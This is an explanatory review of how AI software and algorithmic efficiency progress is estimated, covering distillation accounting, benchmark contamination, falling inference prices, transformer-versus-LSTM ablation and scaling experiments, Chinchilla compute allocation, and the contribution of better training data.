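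Distillation creates the largest gap between the compute that analysts count for a model and the compute that made the model possible. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP and distils it into a small model of about equal capability with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The apparent gain is about 33-fold if the analyst counts only the small model's compute, and it shrinks as the analyst includes more of the large model's compute.

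| Compute charged to the small model | Total FLOP | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 3 × 10²³ | 33× |
| Its own training and a tenth of the large model's | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.7× |
| Its own training and all of the large model's | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | None |

The first row applies to a developer who already has access to the large model, and the last to one who has to build both models. The middle row would apply if the developer used the large model to produce ten small ones and divided its training compute equally among them.

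Synthetic data creates the same problem. Developers often have a large model write or rewrite training text for a smaller one. Analysts usually don't count the compute used to train the large model or to generate the text.

Distillation can make small models appear more compute-efficient every year, not just when developers first adopt it, even if nobody improves the method. The large models that small ones learn from improve partly because developers give them more training compute each year, so a small model trained with a fixed amount of compute can keep improving through a better teacher model. A study of catch-up progress can reasonably count this as an efficiency gain. Including it in an estimate of effective compute at the frontier would count some of the growth in physical compute a second time, as software progress.

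Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered the estimated progress only from 6-fold to about 5-fold a year. This is a weak test because developers often don't disclose distillation, and even leading models may rely on it. Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

Most compute estimates also omit post-training. If post-training adds 10% to a model's training compute, leaving it out makes the model look 1.1 times as efficient as it is. If a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, the omission doubles the apparent gain. This mattered little for most models in these studies, but it matters more as developers expand reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, developers publish too little about post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend in its efficiency.

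### Training for the test

Newer models may also score higher because developers trained them for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. In 2023, few developers trained models to use software tools over many steps, and none could prepare for benchmarks that did not exist yet. An index that gives weight to tool use or newer benchmarks makes older models look weak. Benchmark questions can also end up in the training text.

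Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 onwards. Leading developers had published scores on the first group but not on the second. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, so the result is not statistically significant.

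A difference of 0.12 is still large in terms of compute. With $k$ at 0.168, it corresponds to a factor of $e^{0.12/0.168}$, or about 2. If the whole difference had built up over one year, removing it would halve that year's estimated progress from a factor of 6 to a factor of 3. If it built up more slowly, or if all models benefited equally, the effect on the trend would be smaller. The comparison also can't detect training that raises scores on both groups without improving performance in practical work.

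### What falling inference prices measure

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses prices to study efficiency. It calculates what it cost to run benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. The token count matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per question. The paper then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

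The main analysis covers the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. A separate analysis covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them.

| Models | Fall in price a year, science questions (GPQA) | Fall in price a year, mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Best value, all | 5.3× | 11.7× |
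| Best value, open-weight | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Best value, open-weight, after hardware | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| All open-weight, after hardware | 0.85× (0.4–1.7) | 1.9× (1.0–3.6) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. Epoch estimates that price-performance grows by 35% or 49% a year, and using these rates instead would change the 3.2 only slightly, to 3.4 or 3.1 respectively.

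The choice of models matters much more. Across all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given science score did not clearly fall. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers also design models for speed and for other tasks, so many models are poor value on any one test. Prices also fell at different rates for different scores on the science questions, from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest to 31-fold for the highest.

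The estimate of about 3 does not measure training efficiency. A developer could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, or one with 50 billion parameters on 4 trillion. Both runs use 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, but the smaller model needs half as many operations per token at inference. If the two perform about equally well, choosing the smaller one reduces inference compute without making training more efficient.

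Lower prices also include gains from faster number formats and better utilisation, which the identity for effective compute counts separately.

In the price data, best-value models improved on the science questions at only about half their usual rate when the cost of running the test was held fixed. In mathematics, the rate was about a sixth lower. The cost of running the models with record scores also rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Some of the improvement that studies of training compute attribute to software therefore came from spending more to run the models.

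### Why several estimates come out near 3

Several unrelated estimates of progress are close to 3 times a year, which could look like independent confirmation.

| Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| The 2024 language-model study | Pretraining compute for a given perplexity |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Training compute for a given capability, with some post-training gains |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The price of running a model for a given score, after hardware |
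| Anthropic's safety policy | Gains from post-training |

Epoch AI gives the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker an interval of 2 to 40, which is also compatible with most of the higher estimates. Anthropic describes its figure as informal and gives no reasoning for it. If pretraining and post-training each improved threefold a year and the gains multiplied, total software progress would be ninefold a year. The agreement between the numbers is therefore no reason to treat threefold as the total.

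Distillation can quickly lower the price of reaching a given score while architectures barely change. A new architecture can lower perplexity without changing what users pay if the developer uses the savings to train a larger model. Price and perplexity may happen to fall at similar rates for different reasons.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines the 3.2-fold fall in inference prices with three estimates of training efficiency and gets a combined rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He asks whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed supply of chips. Inference matters most for that question because the compute needed to run a model determines how many automated researchers the chips can support. In his simulations, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether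 the acceleration would sustain itself. His pooled figure is lower than most recent estimates of training efficiency, but it combines older results and adds no new measurement.

### A best guess of 10 times a year

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the benchmark study's first author, estimated software progress including post-training at around 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He described the evidence as poor and said his answer might change from day to day.

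Ho supports the case for rapid progress with a comparison of models as well as fitted trends. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although the two used about the same training compute. Comparing that improvement with the gains older GPT models got from extra compute implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. This supports a rate of several times a year, but not as high as 10. The comparison also doesn't show how much of gpt-oss-20b's performance came from distillation.

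A tenfold gain per year is hard to believe over a longer period. Epoch AI points out that almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so progress at that rate would have made training nearly a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and different forms of attention, but its basic design is still close to GPT-2's, so architecture alone seems unlikely to explain a gain that large.

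## Controlled experiments on architectures and training methods

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one part of the training method and keep everything else the same. This avoids the selection problem that Whitfill raised about studies of past models, which compare training runs that differ in many ways at once. In small models, the architecture and training changes tested this way reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. But the transformer's advantage over older designs seems to grow with the size of the run. Extrapolating that growth to a typical notable model of 2023 gives a total reduction of about 3,360-fold, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

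### How an ablation gives a compute-equivalent gain

An ablation removes one component from a working system to find out how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues used ablations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to measure savings in compute, starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each component, they did the following:

1. They replaced it with its older counterpart and left the rest of the model alone.
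2. They trained this version at several learning rates, because an older component may need a different setting.
3. They found how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.
4. They divided that by the compute the modern model needed, which gives the newer component's compute-equivalent gain.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each block of the model instead of after it | 1.87× |
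| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

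Most of these gains are small, and they depend on the set-up. For example, SGD trained well only with small batches, and rotary encoding may help more on texts longer than the 128 tokens used here. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains from it than later papers that include it in a comparison.

### Why the gains do not simply multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from separate changes to the transformer did not multiply when the changes were combined, although researchers often assume that changes worth factors of 2 and 3 are worth a factor of 6 together. They built an old-style transformer, similar to the original 2017 design, with the older position encoding, normalisation, non-linear function and learning-rate schedule. The modern transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one, while the separate gains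 multiply to 3.55.

They also found that the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 times. This comparison adds little independent evidence, because the 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by the old-style transformer's gain over the LSTM, about 6.

Their explanation is that the parts of a system suit one another, so an old component may do worse in a modern transformer than it did in an old one. Similarly, a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would overstate the modern engine's importance.

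The size of the shortfall is less certain. The 1.33 comes from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to many training runs. When they compared individual runs, which is presumably how they measured the single changes, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the old-style one, much closer to 3.55.

### Training LSTMs and transformers at different sizes

To find out whether these gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained all three designs at a range of sizes. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each model trained on up to 40 tokens of web text per parameter, so by the 6ND rule the largest runs used about 1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for an LSTM and 2 × 10¹⁷ for a transformer. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s.

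They chose learning rates separately for each design. At each of 11 model widths, they tried eight learning rates in short runs and used the results to predict the best rate for every size. The LSTM followed a strong recipe from 2017, except that they removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout helps when a model sees the same text many times, but here it made the LSTM worse.

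They then took the lowest loss each design achieved at each level of compute, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP.

| Design | Loss above 1.9 | Cut from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | $39.7\,C^{-0.067}$ | 14% |
| Old-style transformer | $74.9\,C^{-0.089}$ | 19% |
| Modern transformer | $86.2\,C^{-0.093}$ | 19% |

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate as compute grows, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from one to the other as constant. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind. The modern transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and, by the fitted curves, about 25 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

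Earlier work had given mixed results. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in speech models. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between transformers and hybrids of the two designs when they increased the amount of data.

### From two slopes to a growing gain

If the loss above the floor is $aC^{-p}$ for the old method and $bC^{-q}$ for the new one, a new run with compute $C/f$ matches an old run with compute $C$ when

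$$aC^{-p} = b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-q}$$

Solving for the gain $f$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

For the LSTM and the old-style transformer, the exponent on $C$ is $1 - 0.067/0.089$, or about 0.25, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8.

Here $C$ is the budget of the old method. One can also start from a transformer with budget $C$ and ask how many times as much compute an LSTM would need to match it. Solving the same equation for the LSTM's budget gives

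$$g(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/p} C^{\,q/p-1}$$

This second gain is larger and grows faster, as the published constants show.

| Budget (FLOP) | Saving for someone who spent this on an LSTM | Extra compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer with this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7× | 14× |
| 10¹⁷ | 13× | 29× |
| 10²⁰ | 70× | 280× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 230× | 1,400× |

The columns differ because they compare the designs at different levels of loss. In the last row, the first saving is for matching an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The second is for matching a transformer trained with the same budget. The transformer reaches a much lower loss, where the gap between the designs is wider. Anyone who quotes a gain that depends on scale therefore has to say which design's budget it refers to.

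### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The gain from transformers depends on developers dividing their compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. For two years, many followed a rule that worked poorly for large runs. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best number of parameters grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is training compute. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

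The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and training data should grow about equally. The study's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and the same training compute but a quarter of the data (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Later work traced the error of Kaplan and colleagues to the small size of their models, their omission of the vocabulary tables from the parameter count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of every run.

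Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct and used it to predict the loss under each rule. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the predictions are:

| | Kaplan's balance | Chinchilla's balance |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Loss due to finite model size | 0.09 | 0.19 |
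| Loss due to finite data | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Total loss above the floor | 0.53 | 0.43 |

With Chinchilla's balance, a run needs only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to get within 0.53 of the floor, so the gain is about 3.7.

The gain depends on scale. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules recommend models of nearly the same size, so switching between them saves almost no compute. The formula gives a gain of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 18 at 10²⁴. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it wasted little compute until runs became very large. Finding it also required many expensive runs.

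### The total gain at 2023 budgets

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results to estimate how much more compute an LSTM would have needed to match a notable 2023 model. Their published factors imply a budget of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for that model.

| Change | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| From an LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
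| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** | **100%** |

Based on the fitted curves, moving from an LSTM to a well-balanced transformer gives a gain of about 1,300-fold. Dividing that by 3.7 gives the 352 in the first row. The last factor combines the small total gain from the changes Gundlach and colleagues ablated with a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, a figure they took from other papers.

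These figures come from the paper's 2026 revision. The first version, from 2025, gave 6,930-fold for 2023 budgets and 21,400-fold for a 2025 budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is why some accounts give a total above 20,000.

The revised total is about a sixth of the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from past models. The first version had a smaller gap, which it attributed to better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small inventions that the experiments did not cover. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that the first version's total was suspiciously close to 22,000, because it left out methods for handling long texts that should have accounted for some of the saving.

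Both totals are too imprecise for either to confirm or refute the other. The result also depends on the chosen budget. GPT-4, from the same year, used roughly 1,500 times the budget in the calculation. At that scale, the gain from switching from an LSTM to a transformer would be 11 times as large, and the total would be about 37,000 even if the gain from the other changes were no larger.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

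The fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 transformer, more than a hundred million times as much as the largest LSTM run in the experiments used. This extrapolation could be wrong, because a trend can fit a straight line on a logarithmic chart very well over a short range and still bend later.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's. They changed the difference by 25% in each direction while holding fixed the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without that restriction, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but the altered curves no longer matched the measured losses. The estimate of irreducible loss affected the total much less.

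A change of 25% is several times the statistical uncertainty in the exponents, which is at most 0.001. Tuning is a more likely source of error. If better settings would help large LSTMs more than small ones, the LSTM's true exponent is higher and the gain grows more slowly. The published settings offer some grounds for concern:

- The LSTM carried errors back through only 32 tokens during training, while the transformer could relate tokens across all 128. This may have held the LSTM back more at larger sizes, where models learn subtler patterns.
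- The LSTM had one layer at every size, while the transformers got deeper as they grew. A two-layer LSTM did worse at every size tested, but that may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

However, the transformer's exponent agrees with the one from another study that used the same tokenization method and similar data, so the transformer side of the comparison is probably sound.

The two transformers' exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, also differ enough to matter over such a long range, though Gundlach and colleagues treat them as equal. Taken literally, the fits would raise the modern transformer's gain over the old-style one from the constant 1.33 used in the total to about 2 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

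A larger LSTM run would be a good test of whether the gap between LSTMs and transformers keeps growing with compute. The fits predict that an old-style transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10²⁰ FLOP using a seventieth of the compute. If the gap stopped growing at 10¹⁷ FLOP, the transformer would need about a thirteenth.

Because the 3,360-fold figure is based on counting operations, it also leaves out one of the transformer's main practical advantages. An LSTM has to process the tokens of a text in order, whereas a transformer can process them all at once during training and so use many chips efficiently.

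### How the reference model changes the rate of progress

When a gain depends on scale, software can seem to improve even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method but increasing amounts of compute. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because each model is larger than the last and the advantage over LSTMs increases with scale. If dense transformers are the baseline instead, the gain stays constant at a factor of 2.

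The 63% comes almost entirely from growth in compute. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, then by the second formula above, the gain over an LSTM is multiplied by $4.2^{\,q/p-1}$ each year, an increase of 60% with the old-style transformer's exponent and 75% with the modern one's.

Both growth rates can be correct, but they have different uses. The rate measured against LSTMs shows how much more today's developers would have to spend if nobody had invented the transformer. It is not evidence that next year's models will be more efficient than this year's at the same budget.

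Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might develop, illustrates the difference in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), using figures from the first version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold for developers whose budgets followed the trend, but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The constants in the revised version give about 160-fold for the 10¹⁸ FLOP budget.

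Most of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the switch to the transformer. A developer who had already made that switch and kept the same small budget would have gained very little from the other changes.

The growth rate of zero depends on mixture-of-experts models giving the same twofold gain at every scale, which they probably do not. Forethought cites two estimates that grow with compute, one of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. A commenter on the forum post *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* reads a third paper as showing a 3-fold gain when a model uses one eighth of its experts for each token and a 6-fold gain when it uses one thirty-second. The commenter argues that many comparisons understate the gain because mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter than dense models do.

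These estimates differ widely, but all exceed 2. If the gain does grow with compute, the same series of models would show some progress even compared with dense transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version that newer ways of increasing the number of experts may depend on scale, but those methods fall outside the period they study.

Even a correct account of the past would not show what researchers would achieve with a fixed supply of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

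### Experiments on somewhat larger models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used models several times larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues. They started with a version of GPT-2 that lacked several later improvements, added them one at a time, and trained each version for 50,000 steps at two sizes. To calculate the gain, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps a version needed to match the starting model's final loss. If a version never matched it, they used that version's own best loss as the target.

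| Addition | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the calculation between attention heads, and sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues class these two methods as "compute-dependent", meaning that they mainly help large training runs, and the first three as "compute-independent".

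The results fit these labels only loosely. The combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. The compute-dependent changes did better in the larger model but never reached a gain above 1. The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. Its lowest loss in the larger model was 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the starting model, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

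Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs were short. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the full-size model would need about 600,000 steps to finish training. A method that speeds up early training could therefore look better here than it would in a complete run.

In these experiments, unlike in the ablations, the gains almost multiplied. The product of the three separate gains is 3.65 in the smaller model, where the measured combined gain was 3.48, and 1.92 in the larger one, where it was 1.80. One possible reason for the difference from the ablations is that Sanderson and colleagues added new parts to an old model, while Gundlach and colleagues put old parts into a modern one. If the Model T explanation is right, putting old parts into a modern model would exaggerate each part's contribution.

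Sanderson and colleagues estimated the gain from the transformer itself using published translation results. The smaller of two early transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match or beat its best rival, which used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as a group of older models that used 1.2 × 10²¹. These comparisons imply gains of about 23 and 52, which Sanderson and colleagues round to a range of 20 to 50.

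The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues give gains of about 90 and 175 times at the same transformer budgets. The translation systems were built for a different task, and the older group used a different design from an LSTM, so the figures need not agree. But the translation results are among the few measurements from runs well above 10¹⁷ FLOP, and they suggest that the extrapolated gain may be too high by a factor of three or four.

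*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary by a member of the study's team, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent changes. That share comes mostly from the literature, since the experiments did not cover mixture-of-experts models or the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

### Gains after pretraining

All of these experiments measure the loss in predicting text, so they leave out post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also works better at larger scales. The method strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so a model that never succeeds can't learn from it. But Forethought calls the evidence inconclusive, and the idea would be hard to test because the result also depends on all earlier training.

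If post-training gains grow with scale, they would also affect the estimates based on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues modeled capability as $k \ln F + q$ and measured software progress as growth in $q$. A method that helps large runs more than small ones would raise $k$ as well. The yearly saving in compute would then vary with the level of capability, and a single rate such as 6 times a year would be only an average.

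## The part played by better training data

The architecture experiments kept the training text fixed, so they could not measure the gains from choosing better text. Those gains look large, at least in small models. On a set of mostly multiple-choice tests, switching from a 2019 dataset to a 2025 one cut the compute needed about 12-fold, while six years of changes to the model cut it less than fourfold. Other evidence suggests a gain closer to threefold, and none of it comes from very large models.

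### From web pages to training text

Most training text starts as web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed for comparing ways to prepare this text. Researchers select text from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens, train a model on their selection with a fixed recipe, and run a fixed set of tests. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tests and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers. Only the text changes, so differences in score come from the text or from random variation between runs.

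Preparing the text usually takes these steps:

1. A program extracts the readable text from each page's code. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, two careful extractors led to CORE scores of 24.1 and 24.5, while Common Crawl's own text files led to 20.7.
2. Simple rules remove spam and other obvious junk.
3. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so that the model does not spend compute on the same text again and again.
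4. A trained classifier scores the remaining pages, and developers keep the best.
5. Developers choose a mixture, for example by adding books, code or Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues found that the classifier was a key step. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages. It judges a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, so running it on billions of pages takes relatively little compute. They kept the 10% of pages that it scored highest.

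The choice of good examples for the classifier mattered a lot. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 when the examples were instructions and answers, plus popular posts from a forum for simple explanations. It scored 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles, below the 36.9 from RefinedWeb, a web dataset prepared without such a classifier. People's judgements of quality were also a poor guide to which pages would help.

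Filtering changes which data mixture works best. Replacing a third of C4, an older web dataset, with sources such as Wikipedia and books raised the score by 2.2 points, but the same replacement in the classifier-filtered text lowered it by 1.2 points.

A larger dataset also saves compute by reducing repetition. If a developer has too little text for a run, the model has to train on the same text several times, and later passes teach it less than new text would. Strict filtering makes repetition more likely because it removes most of the text.

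Testing a data filter used to require a full training run. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reduced the compute needed from 1,200 GPU-hours to about 110. They take a one-billion-parameter model that has almost finished training, make the candidate text 30% of its last 10 billion training tokens, and check whether the model's scores improve. They used this method to choose good examples for their own classifier, which selected about a trillion tokens of English text.

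### Why loss cannot rank training sets

Studies of architecture usually compare models by their loss, but loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A model trained and tested on repetitive adverts could reach a very low loss while learning almost nothing. Ordinary web datasets also differ in predictability. Gundlach and colleagues cite a single study of two such datasets, with estimates of irreducible loss between 1.68 and 2.01.

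Testing every model on the same text only partly solves the problem, because a model has an advantage if its training text resembles the test text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text. They measured loss on many kinds of writing, from legal opinions to film subtitles, and fitted a scaling law for each. When they ranked 14 filtered datasets by the fitted constants, rankings from different test texts agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46.

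Researchers compare training sets by benchmark scores, so the measured gain depends on the benchmark. The 2024 language-model study, which used perplexity, could have missed much of the benefit of better data.

### The argument that most progress is data progress

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues that better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks models are tested on.

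He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores. Llama 2 was trained on mostly unselected web pages that happened to contain some mathematics and code, while Qwen3's training data included huge numbers of synthetic problems in both. Llama 2 would probably still do better on a test of obscure forum posts from 2008, where the newer data might give a compute-equivalent gain below 1, but nobody runs such a test.

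His other evidence is AI labs' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written and human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs as far as he could tell. The labs were paying doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and were also buying copies of popular websites in which models could practise tasks.

Beren writes from experience in the field and concedes that, without detailed evidence, his case is "theoretically just vibes". The Qwen3 comparison doesn't hold compute fixed, because Qwen3 also trained on more text. In 2025, he also thought that architecture and optimisers were starting to matter more again.

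Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers this the best case for data he knows of, and finds the point about synthetic data and distillation the strongest, although both can hide compute spent on a larger model. He adds that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than methods whose gains depend on scale. But he is not sure this explanation fits the numbers, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

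### Crossing model recipes with training sets

As a direct test, Beren proposed training old and new model recipes on both old and new text with the same compute. An experiment published in September 2026 did this with one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

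They trained models with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the loss on held-out text from the same dataset to pick the best balance between parameters and tokens. Every run used the same tokeniser and texts of 2,048 tokens. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, and found how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the score of an older one. These are the gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with error ranges for the yearly rates in brackets:

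| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training text only | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |

The researchers calculate the total gain from data and the model using the yearly rate. They divide 12.0 by 3.7 and report that data contributed 3.24 times as much as the model. On a log scale the difference is smaller, with data accounting for 66% of the sum of the two separate gains and the model for 34%.

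Even the joint rate is well below the threefold yearly gain that the 2024 language-model study found. The researchers suggest that their runs were too small to benefit from some innovations, and that other recipes, datasets or tests would have given different numbers.

### Why the two gains do not multiply to 44

If the gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44 over six years. The measured joint rate of 1.57 per year gives $1.57^6$, or about 15. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference, because even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26, while the high end of the joint range gives only 20.

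Yet the researchers conclude that the gains are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{model effect} + \text{data effect}$$

which accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. But additive scores only make compute gains multiply if extra compute raises every model's score at the same rate. Suppose each doubling of compute adds $k$ points, a better model adds $m$ and better data adds $d$. Separately they are worth $m/k$ and $d/k$ doublings, and together they are worth $(m+d)/k$, so the gains multiply. If $k$ differs between combinations, they don't.

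Results from Li and colleagues suggest that $k$ does depend on the data. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 140 billion and 280 billion tokens. Doubling the tokens, and so the compute, added 3.2 points with FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and 4.8 points with DCLM-Baseline, their own filtered dataset. If each doubling adds 1.5 times as many points, a model improvement that adds a fixed number of points saves fewer doublings. A gain of 3.7 would shrink to $3.7^{1/1.5}$, or about 2.4, and the joint gain would be 29 instead of 44. Applying these slopes from larger models is speculative, and the difference between them would explain only about two fifths of the gap on a log scale.

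The 88% is also a weak test of independence because it averages over all 49 combinations, while the joint gain depends on only two, the oldest pair and the newest. The researchers trained each combination only once for this grid, so they could not separate interaction from noise.

The overlap between the gains makes data's share depend on the order of counting. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, the joint gain of 15 can be divided in two ways:

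| Counted first | Credited to data | Credited to the model | Data's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Model | about 4× | 3.7× | 52% |

Data comes out ahead in both rows, but only barely in the second. The average of the two shares is 72%.

### Whether the result holds for large models

The researchers suspect that data quality matters less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk text crowds out useful text, while a large model may be able to learn from almost any text. Large models also need so many tokens that a strict filter would force developers to repeat the remaining text many times.

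Dataset size matters more as runs grow, though, and this experiment barely tested its effect. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 1,700 passes through OpenWebText or about 16 through the English part of Ultra-FineWeb. At that scale, the size of the larger web datasets is itself an improvement.

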